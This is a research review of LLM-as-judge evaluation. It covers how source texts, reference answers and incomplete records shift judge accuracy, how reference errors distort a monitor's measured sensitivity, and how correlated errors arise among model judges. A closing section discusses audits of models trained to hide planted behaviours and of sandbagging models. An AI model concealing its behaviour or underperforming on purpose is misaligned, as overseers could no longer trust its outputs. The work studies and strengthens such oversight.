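Kumar and colleagues used seven public benchmarks. Within each comparison, they kept the judge and its basic instructions the same and changed only the material the judge received. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

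The three judges had balanced accuracy little better than chance without the source, but reached 0.775 to 0.795 on 1,100 claims when given it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet without the source it scored well below what the cheapest judge scored with the source. We would expect this from the accuracy ceiling, although three judges with similar scores can't show where that ceiling is.

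The source didn't always help this much. For summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In two sets of translations from English, judges found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer of the marked errors when they had the source sentence.

A judge kept 98% of its recall when it received only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source text. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which made the result miss the target the researchers had set in advance.

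### Silence read as denial

Many evaluators already have a reference answer for each question, so giving it to the judge seems like an obvious improvement. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 310 news summaries, using the original articles and a human-written summary of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 632 sentences, of which 320 contained errors and 312 did not.

| What the judge received with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Share of flags that were right |
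|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 54.4% |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 73.9% |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 53.5% |
| Both | 93% | 70% | 57.9% |

Giving the judge the article raised the share of its flags that were right by 19.5 percentage points. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article erased 16 of those points, and the judge flagged more than twice as many correct sentences as it had with the article alone.

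The likely reason is that two good summaries of an article pick different facts. If the summary being judged mentions the mayor's age and the reference summary doesn't, the judge flags the sentence as unsupported, even though the article supports it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge leans on the reference because two short texts are easier to compare than a sentence and a long article. They did not test this explanation separately.

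Irrelevant evidence had a similar effect. When the judge checked answers against passages that belonged to a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. It also caught 76% of the real errors, compared with 61% with no passages. But the wrong passages held no information about those errors, so the judge was probably flagging more text and hitting some of them by chance.

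A reference is much more useful when a question has only one correct answer, because any answer that disagrees with it is wrong. On the questions with one correct and one invented answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the supporting facts. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Kev-4B, a small judge that was right 88% of the time with a reference on questions with a checkable answer. On a test of following precise instructions, which many responses can satisfy, it was right only 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

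Kumar and colleagues wrote down each prediction, with a numerical target, before the experiment it applied to. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the target, and the results went in the predicted direction for 50. Most of the quantitative predictions from the underlying theory, which was taken from cybernetics, failed. The predictions that held included that the judge would do worse with a reference summary than with the article, and no better with both than with the article alone. Two repeat runs of the reference conditions gave almost the same results, but they used the same judge and the same set of summaries. The test with single-answer questions was exploratory and was added later.

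### Acting on the judge's complaints

False alarms do more damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had two models write 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. A judge listed the faults in each response, the model revised it, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met.

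Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%. They met 87% when the researchers told the models to revise without feedback, 88% with feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions, and 90% with a perfect list of faults from the program.

Using the uninformed judge's feedback, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as faults, and the model broke them by trying to correct them. The other 146 broke as a side effect of edits aimed at something else. When the researchers repeated the process for three rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

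Hiding the whole instruction from the judge is an extreme test. In a more realistic one, the judge sees the user's request but not the formatting rules, which a developer may have put elsewhere. Feedback from this judge still lowered the result by 8 percentage points.

On other tasks, it is less clear that the feedback caused the decline. When the judge saw a factual question but not the supporting facts, its feedback reduced the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%, but an instruction to revise with no feedback reduced it almost as much, to 74%. On arithmetic problems, the bare instruction cut correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while the uninformed judge's feedback cut them only to 85%. A model can reread a task's instructions and notice a rule it missed, but a finished calculation gives it nothing new to check, so being asked to revise may push it to change a right answer.

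### A missing entry that clears the answer

The summaries show what happens when a record lists things that support an answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested the opposite kind, a record that lists faults. They used technical standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's rules, and drew 48 replacements from the publisher's index of which documents have replaced which.

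For each replaced document, the researchers wrote an answer that cited it as current after its replacement had come out. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In most conditions, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, three judges caught all 48 outdated citations and the fourth caught 47. This is weak evidence of their skill, because a simple program that looks up the record would catch all 48.

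The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old documents as "in force". To measure false alarms, they added 48 correct answers citing older documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced. The record was also correct about those documents.

| Judge | Caught of 24: texts only | With damaged record | With record and warning | False alarms of 48: texts only | With damaged record | With record and warning |
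|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge did worse on the 24 items with the damaged record than with no record, although it had the same two documents both times. In most of the misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any concern. The same thing happened when the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves shared 12 items.

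The record could mislead the judges even without a false line. When the researchers changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught 6, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma still caught none. The judges treated the absence of a replacement from the list as evidence that the old document was still current.

When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the judges recovered most of the catches they had lost. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but Claude's was not, partly because it had lost fewer catches. The false alarms also returned. A judge that weighed the record against the documents case by case would have had no reason to flag the updated standards, since the record was right about them and the warning concerned only missing replacements. These judges seem more likely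 to have stopped using the record and gone back to the texts.

Even in the texts-only results, judges may have relied partly on similar titles. Every updated standard that a judge wrongly flagged had a title almost identical to the newer document's, and Gemma rarely caught a replacement whose title had changed. Internet standards often keep their titles, but contract amendments may look nothing like the original contract, so judges could do much worse on them.

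### When the judge disagrees with the reference

The judges in the standards test abandoned a conclusion they could reach from the documents because a record pointed to a different one. Judges don't always defer to the record. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. One altered reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A judge following its instructions should have accepted "Bing Russell" and rejected "Shere Khan".

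GPT-4o often did not follow false references when grading. On a set of science questions, its accuracy, measured against the reference it was given, fell from 98.5% with the real references to 49.8% with random false ones. With the false references, it marked most answers wrong, rejecting 86% of those that matched the reference and 85.5% of the true ones. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small reasoning model, scored 58.3% on the same test but accepted most answers, including 92.7% of those that matched the false reference and 76% of the true ones.

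Lee, Hwang and colleagues count GPT-4o's rejection of "Bing Russell" as a failure because it disobeyed the instructions, but the rejection is correct as a statement about the book. Overruling a reference makes the score more accurate if the reference contains a mistake, and less accurate if the reference reflects something that has changed since the judge's training. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges expert answers with errors deliberately added, the judges sometimes overruled these references correctly, but overall the references misled them. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one.

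Judges seem less likely to follow a reference that contradicts a strongly held belief. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the reference answer with one the judge already believed, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the false answer was a famous person than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly than for those that never do. Judges also resisted absurd replacements more than plausible ones. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2, often because its reasoning led it to use its own knowledge instead.

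By contrast, GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points, and on the science questions it accepted 98.8% of the answers that matched a random false reference. Evaluators want a judge to follow the reference this closely, provided the references are correct.

### Why judges follow some records and ignore others

The strength of the judge's prior could explain part of the contrast between these studies. GPT-4o had a strong prior about who Mowgli's enemy was, while the judges in the standards test had to infer a replacement from two abstracts, which is weaker evidence for contradicting an official-looking record. But Shah and colleagues did not measure their judges' prior knowledge of the standards. The judges were also different models, so the contrast may come from the models as much as from the task.

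The way evaluators describe a record also matters. In the standards test, calling the damaged record "an unverified note from an automated tagger" raised GPT-5.5's catches from 9 to 24 and Gemini's from 1 to 18, but it had little effect on Gemma, which caught only 2. The line was as short and as close to the question as before, which counts against the idea that judges follow a record simply because it is easy to notice and use. That idea may still hold for the news summaries, where both texts were reliable and the judge seemed to make the easier comparison.

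It is also unclear whether a judge that passes an outdated citation has detected the conflict between the record and the evidence. Shah and colleagues explored this by letting judges report such a conflict. Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 missing replacements, so it could probably detect the conflict in many of the cases it had passed without comment. Gemma reported one three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never. Those three may have missed the conflict, or they may have detected it and given the record more weight.

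An experiment that separated these explanations would vary the judge's prior knowledge, the record's apparent authority and its position in the prompt, using the same questions and judges throughout. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) sets out a way to test position. The researchers give a judge of audio clips a wrong label and count how often it repeats the label, then move the same label to four different places in the prompt. If there are K possible labels, a judge choosing at random among the others after ruling out the true one would repeat the wrong label 1/(K − 1) of the time, so they rescale the result to make that rate zero:

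adjusted rate = (observed rate − 1/(K − 1)) / (1 − 1/(K − 1))

With five possible labels, chance is 25%, so a judge that repeats the wrong label 40% of the time has an adjusted rate of 0.20. A judge whose rate changes a lot when the label changes position is responding to that position as well as to the audio.

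## How reference errors change the measured accuracy of a judge or monitor

Mistakes in the reference standard can make a judge look better or worse than it is, depending on how common failures are and whether the judge and the reference are wrong about the same cases.

### A good monitor that appears to miss most failures

Suppose a company runs a monitor over 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work, and 2,000 of them (2%) contain misbehaviour. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Reviewers then label every transcript from a short summary, and their labels, which have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, serve as the reference standard. Assume for now that the monitor's and reviewers' errors are conditionally independent, given whether a transcript contains misbehaviour.

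The reviewers label 3,560 transcripts as bad, but only 1,600 of them are. The other 1,960 are good transcripts that the reviewers misjudged. The monitor flags 1,440 of the 1,600 bad transcripts and about 20 of the 1,960 good ones.

| | Reviewers say bad | Reviewers say good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 1,460 | 1,320 | 2,780 |
| Monitor passes it | 2,100 | 95,120 | 97,220 |
| Total | 3,560 | 96,440 | 100,000 |

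The monitor's measured sensitivity is therefore 1,460 / 3,560, or 41%. The monitor correctly passed about 1,940 of the transcripts that the reviewers misjudged, but each counts as a miss.

In general, if p is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the monitor's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR are the reference's, then

measured sensitivity = [p × Se × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − SpR)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)]

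measured specificity = [p × (1 − Se) × (1 − SeR) + (1 − p) × Sp × SpR] / [p × (1 − SeR) + (1 − p) × SpR]

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the same formulas using numbers of patients.

The measured sensitivity falls to 41% because of the term (1 − p) × (1 − SpR) in the denominator of the first formula, which is the share of all transcripts that are good but that the reviewers call bad. If the reviewers never called a good transcript bad, that term would be zero and the measured sensitivity would be exactly 90%, however many bad transcripts they missed. If they caught every bad transcript but misjudged 2% of the good ones, it would rise only to 46%. With the reviewers' original error rates, even a perfect monitor would have a measured sensitivity of just 45%.

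The damage depends heavily on prevalence, as the same monitor and reviewers show at other failure rates.

| Prevalence | Reviewers' "bad" labels that are right | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 16% | 98.9% |
| 2% | 45% | 41% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 83.9% |

At a 50% failure rate, measured specificity falls instead, because a large share of the transcripts that the reviewers call good are bad ones they missed. Adding failures to a test set with an imperfect reference can therefore raise a monitor's measured sensitivity from 4% to 74%.

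When violations are rare, even labels with low error rates can make a good monitor look poor. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model labeler that catches 90% of rule-breaking items and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable ones. If 0.1% of the content breaks the rules, about half the items it flags are acceptable. A perfect monitor scored against those labels would appear to miss about half the violations.

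Reference errors distort comparisons between monitors less than they distort the scores themselves. Under conditional independence, the measured Youden's index equals the true one multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reference and the prevalence. The factor is the share of "bad" labels that are right, plus the share of "good" labels that are right, minus one. Here it is 0.445, which shrinks the monitor's index from 0.89 to 0.40. It would shrink another monitor's index in the same proportion, so the monitor with the higher true index would still score higher on the same transcripts, apart from sampling error.

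### Labels extracted from radiology reports

*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates how label errors change measured accuracy when hospitals use a language model to turn radiology reports into labels and then test image-reading software against those labels. The researchers created 10,000 artificial cases at each of several prevalences and varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%.

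At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect image-reading model had a measured sensitivity of about 53% when the labels had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity. The paper's abstract gives the labels' specificity as 95%, but its results section gives 90%. The formula supports the results section, since it gives a measured sensitivity of about 53% for labels with 90% specificity and 69% for labels with 95%. At a prevalence of 90%, the perfect model's measured specificity fell instead, to about 53%, when the labels missed 10% of disease cases.

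The researchers also tested a model whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 95%. They calculated its best and worst possible measured results by varying how much its errors overlapped with the labels' errors. At 10% prevalence, once the labels' specificity fell below 95%, the model's measured sensitivity was below its true value even in the best case. Chavoshi and colleagues recommend focusing on the labels' specificity when a finding is rare, for instance by adjusting the instructions to the language model.

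In the random simulations, the researchers drew the model's errors independently of the labels' errors. Real software may reproduce some of the labels' errors if its developers trained it on labels from similar reports.

### When the monitor and the record miss the same failures

Suppose an agent fails 1,000 of 10,000 logged tasks. The written record lists 600 of these failures and doesn't list any successful tasks as failures. A monitor that relies on the same record catches 540 of the 600 listed failures and none of the other 400. Its sensitivity measured against the record is 540 / 600, or 90%, but its true sensitivity is 540 / 1,000, or 54%.

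If the monitor never flags a task recorded as successful, its measured specificity is 100%. It has also missed every failure wrongly recorded as a success, because flagging one would have counted as a false alarm.

Shared errors always raise measured sensitivity above what it would be with independent errors. Whether they raise it above the truth depends on how many false accusations the reference makes. Let x be the share of all cases that the monitor and the reference both flag, minus the share they would both flag if they were conditionally independent. Measured sensitivity is too high when

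x > (1 − p) × (1 − SpR) × (Se + Sp − 1)

The right-hand side is the share of cases that the reference wrongly flags, multiplied by the monitor's Youden's index. When a record's only errors are missing failures, as in the agent's logs, the right-hand side is zero, and any positive dependence makes the monitor look better than it is. In the transcript example, where the reviewers also wrongly flag some cases, the right-hand side is 0.017, while x can be at most 0.011. Even if the monitor's errors overlapped with the reviewers' as much as possible, its measured sensitivity would reach only 72%, well below 90%.

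*Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) shows that positively dependent errors can make a test look either better or worse than it is. According to the paper, some medical researchers had argued that such errors make a test look better. In one of the paper's examples, the test and the reference both have 80% sensitivity and specificity, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The test's sensitivity then looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the opposite happens with specificity.

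For instance, suppose that among both diseased and healthy people, the two tests are positive together 8 percentage points more often than they would be if their results were independent. Measured sensitivity is then 69% at a prevalence of 10% and 89% at a prevalence of 90%.

Stronger dependence between the classifier's errors and the reference's can inflate measured accuracy even when positives are rare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a reference with 90% for both, and a prevalence of 10%. With independent errors, the classifier's measured sensitivity was 50%. When all the reference's errors fell on cases the classifier also got wrong, measured sensitivity was 94%.

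Foody also considered a classifier that guesses by coin toss and a reference that is wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also gets wrong. The classifier is wrong on 50% of cases, so it disagrees with the reference on only the remaining 20%. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

### Shared errors among language models

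When one language model checks another, the result depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

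Kim and colleagues then used individual models' answers as the reference for scoring all the others. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understate that of stronger ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A stronger model gets those 80 right and 10 more, but the judge marks the 10 as wrong. If the stronger model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 6 of the remaining 10 questions, it scores 86 instead of 90. A weaker model answers 60 questions correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the other 20, it scores 72 instead of 60. The measured gap between the two models is then 14 points instead of 30.

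A judge that relies on its own knowledge can have a similar bias when it marks free-text answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked answers from a range of models without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

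Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This evidence is correlational. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

Newer models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

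A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what this does to an evaluation. If two judges have error rates e1 and e2 and the correlation between their errors is r, then

share of cases where both are wrong = e1 × e2 + r × √[e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2)]

If two judges each choose wrongly on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs. When one serves as the reference for the other, they disagree on about 6.5%, so the judge being evaluated looks more accurate than it is. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 14.7%, and the judge would look much less accurate than it is.

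Choosing a reference model from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini judges. The correlation between frontier and smaller open-weight judges was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were right just 66% of the time, so they make poor references.

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge the same factual claims. They also tried to read each model's verdict from its internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model whose errors are less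 correlated with the first model's can also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit.

Taking a vote among several judges doesn't remove errors that they all share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges classified about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

High agreement between judges may also indicate problems with the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized "decision models" agreed with each other more than either agreed with the labels. This could be due to the models' shared training, unstated conventions among the people who wrote the labels, or disagreements between those people. According to the paper, its data can't separate these explanations.

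### Recovering the true accuracy

If evaluators know the reference's sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are conditionally independent of the judge's, they can work backwards from the measured figures. Staquet and colleagues published a correction that uses the counts in the two-by-two table. With N for the total number of cases, it is

corrected sensitivity = [all flags × SpR − flags on "good" cases] / ["bad" labels − N × (1 − SpR)]

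corrected specificity = [all passes × SeR − passes on "bad" cases] / [N × SeR − "bad" labels]

Here "good" and "bad" are the reference's labels. For the 100,000 transcripts, this gives

corrected sensitivity = (2,780 × 0.98 − 1,320) / (3,560 − 2,000) = 1,404 / 1,560 = 0.90

corrected specificity = (97,220 × 0.80 − 2,100) / (80,000 − 3,560) = 75,676 / 76,440 = 0.99

The 2,000 in the first calculation is the number of "bad" labels the reviewers would produce if every transcript were good. Subtracting it leaves 1,560, which is the true number of bad transcripts multiplied by the reviewers' Youden index of 0.78. Dividing 1,560 by 78,000 (0.78 × 100,000) therefore gives the true prevalence of 2%.

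Gart and Buck's correction starts from proportions. Let q be the share of cases that the reference labels bad, Se′ and Sp′ the measured rates, and JR the reference's Youden's index. Then

corrected sensitivity = [SpR × q × Se′ + (1 − SpR) × (1 − q) × Sp′ − (1 − SpR) × (SpR − p × JR)] / (p × JR)

In the example, this is (0.0143 + 0.0190 − 0.0193) / 0.0156, which is again 0.90. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues showed that the two corrections are algebraically equivalent, and Sherwin later reached the same conclusion.

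The method also works for a judge calibrated on imperfect human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) covers this case and notes that the human error rates must be measured first, which adds more uncertainty. Correcting the pass rate of the AI outputs is a separate calculation.

### How the corrections behave

In a 2021 comparison, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested the Staquet correction on simulated data. When the reference and the index test made independent errors, the correction was accurate whichever of the two was better, although the researchers recommended samples of more than 200 when the index test was better. They also applied it to data from 261 real patients who had a cell test for precancerous changes. Measured against biopsy, which an earlier study had found to be imperfect, the test had a sensitivity of 65%. The correction raised this to 89%, with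 a confidence interval of 79% to 95%. The interval does not account for uncertainty in the biopsy's own error rates.

When the prevalence was below 10% or above 90%, the correction sometimes gave values below zero or above one. At a prevalence of 2%, the average corrected sensitivity across the simulated samples was about 4.33 trillion. In some samples, the denominator was probably almost zero, because the number of positive labels nearly matched the expected number of false positives.

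The transcript example shows how easily this can happen. If the company thinks the reviewers' specificity is 97.5% when it is really 98%, the corrected sensitivity is 131%. If it thinks the specificity is 98.5%, the result is 69%, which is just as misleading but looks plausible. To estimate the specificity to within half a percentage point, the company would need reliable checks of about 3,000 good transcripts.

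One of Sherwin's examples, with 110 patients and a reference that has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, goes slightly over the limit. Sherwin gives the corrected specificity as 1.00, but the formula returns 1.015.

The 2021 comparison also tested a correction attributed to Brenner, which did worse than Staquet's. In the study of 261 patients, it lowered the cell test's sensitivity from 65% to 50%. Sherwin believes that the researchers misread Brenner, whose equations predict the measured accuracy from the true accuracy. The formula they tested has the same form as the one for measured sensitivity, which supports this reading. Applying it to a measured value distorts that value a second time, and in the transcript example it would turn 41% into 25%. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against Brenner's work.

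Shared errors are a more serious problem. In the supplement by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, every method performed poorly when the test and the reference were conditionally dependent, including a formula intended for positively correlated errors. The researchers suggest latent class models for such cases. These models infer the true status from several imperfect tests, but they also require assumptions.

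Positively dependent errors always make the corrected sensitivity too high, although they can push the measured sensitivity in either direction. The excess is x / (p × JR), so it grows as failures become rarer. In the transcript example, if the errors were independent, about 2% of the monitor's false alarms would fall on transcripts that the reviewers also misjudged. If 10% did, the corrected sensitivity would be 95%, and if 20% did, it would be 101%.

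For the agent's logs, where the record held 60% of the failures, the correction leaves the measured sensitivity at 90%, although the true value is 54%. It also gives a specificity of 104%, which is impossible, so the evaluator can at least tell that something is wrong. But if the monitor had wrongly flagged 5% of the successful tasks, the corrected specificity would be 99% instead of the true 95%. Both estimates would then be believable, and the evaluator could miss the error.

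### An AI assistant scored against two sets of labels

A new reference can also change practical conclusions, such as whether an AI assistant helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without, at least four weeks apart. The assistant was trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the assistant's answers matched the collection's labels on 35 of the 50.

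Measured against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the assistant to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then asked one radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the X-rays without seeing the original labels. This panel placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic, and the main analysis dropped them. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer significant in the main statistical model.

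Dropping images explains most of this change. On the same 27 images, the gain measured against the original labels was also small and not significant. The assistant's apparent benefit came mostly from the 23 doubtful images, where seeing its answer moved 116 decisions towards the original label and 26 away from it. Those changes are improvements only if the original labels are right about images that the panel could not classify.

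The researchers also scored all 50 images twice, once counting the doubtful ones as healthy and once as arthritic. Neither version showed a significant benefit, so changing the labels mattered even when no images were left out. Two other analyses of the 27 images did find a small, significant improvement, so the study doesn't show that the assistant was useless.

Comparing assisted with unassisted students is like comparing two tests against the same reference. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. An assistant trained on the reference's labels could create this situation by passing on errors in those labels to the people who use it. Baltay and colleagues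 looked for this pattern and did not find it. The assistant agreed with the original label on 17 of the 28 images (61%) where the panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the other images.

The panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the original labels. The three readers agreed only slightly on the five-point scale before they discussed the images (kappa 0.18), and their grades were higher on average than the collection's.

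## Alignment and oversight tests scored against written descriptions

Unlike Baltay and colleagues, who could ask a panel to check their X-ray labels, researchers who want to know whether an AI system has a hidden bias or goal usually have no labels to check. Many of them instead train a particular behaviour into a model, write a short description of it and see whether an investigator can find it. The description serves as the reference standard and, like any other reference, can be incomplete or wrong.

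### Guessing a planted behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models this way. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent questions a model using whatever tools the researchers want to compare, then submits up to ten guesses about the behaviour. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the guesses and the description of the planted behaviour, but never interacts with the model. The run counts as a success if any guess captures the behaviour.

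The success rate depends on how close a match the judge requires. The AuditBench judge is told to reject vague or general observations. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used looser instructions in some tests. An introspection adapter is a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. In one test, nine models complied with encrypted harmful requests but otherwise behaved normally. The researchers attached the adapter, asked each model a fixed set of questions, and had another model condense the answers into five guesses. A judge then decided whether at least one guess matched. Its instructions call for "charitable grading", which counts a guess as correct if it would help someone recognize the behaviour.

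The adapter succeeded in 57.8% of runs, and the paper includes one of the successful lists of guesses. One guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a claim the adapter often makes up, and another was that the model responds negatively to every topic. The judge accepted the guess that the model complies with requests uncritically, without refusals or moral caveats. This guess doesn't mention encryption, and it is wrong about ordinary requests. Accepting it is defensible because it captures the danger, but an investigator might make the same guess about almost any chatbot.

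Allowing several guesses makes a lucky match more likely. Suppose the judge accepts a generic guess 8% of the time, whichever model it is about. If five such guesses are independent, the judge rejects all of them with probability 0.92⁵ = 0.66, and so accepts at least one about 34% of the time. With ten guesses, this rises to 57%. Real guesses aren't independent. If they all tend to match the same few descriptions, the rate for five falls towards 8%, and if no two of them ever match the same description, it rises to 40%.

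With a luck rate of 34%, a measured success rate of 57.8% would mean that the investigator really found the behaviour in only about 36% of runs. Lucky matches in about a third of the remaining runs would account for the difference (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.34 = 0.58). The 8% is invented, but evaluators can measure the real luck rate by grading each list against the description of a different model.

AuditBench shows why it is worth also grading answers against the wrong descriptions. Its 14 behaviours appear equally often, so a fixed list naming ten of them would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without any investigation. The introspection adapter, which beat every earlier tool on this benchmark, scored 59%. An investigator would need to know the behaviours in advance to write such a list, but the researchers have published them. The check would expose the list, because it would score about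 as well against the wrong descriptions as against the right ones.

A loose standard also hides differences between behaviours. For a separate measure, Shenoy and colleagues gave the judge worked examples of acceptable matches. In one, the model gives very long answers and the accepted guess is "I have issues with response length", which would fit a model with very short answers equally well. This is more of a concern because Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate, with the adapter often attributing behaviours from its training to models that don't have them.

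### True findings that count as wrong

The description covers only what the researchers meant to plant, but training can have other effects. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations for unplanned behaviours. In 20.3% of them, the model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all these cases came from models given one type of training, and the researchers traced them to a bug. In the data for that training, an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been.

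An investigator that reported only this fault would have been right about the model, but the judge would have marked the run a failure because the fault isn't in any of the descriptions. When an investigator can submit ten guesses, a true but unlisted finding does little harm unless it takes up time or displaces a better guess. It would do more harm in a test that penalized wrong guesses, where every such finding would count as a false alarm.

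Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Their best tool then succeeded 58.0% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues had reported a 53% success rate for the best rival to their adapter, but they probably used the earlier models, so the adapter's six-point lead may not hold on the retrained ones.

Sometimes an investigator finds roughly the right thing but describes it wrongly. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform. The adapter tended to report that the model would fail on some topic, such as current events, unless the user supplied a password. That pattern came from the adapter's own training and didn't match the written description of the models, so the researchers counted any claim of deliberate underperformance. Such claims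 appeared in 33.0% of responses from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% of responses from comparable models that don't sandbag.

A strict judge would have given the adapter little or no credit, but the looser count shows a signal about twice as strong as the background. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the adapter may have picked up on an incidental similarity to its training models, and they had no harmless models of the same size for comparison.

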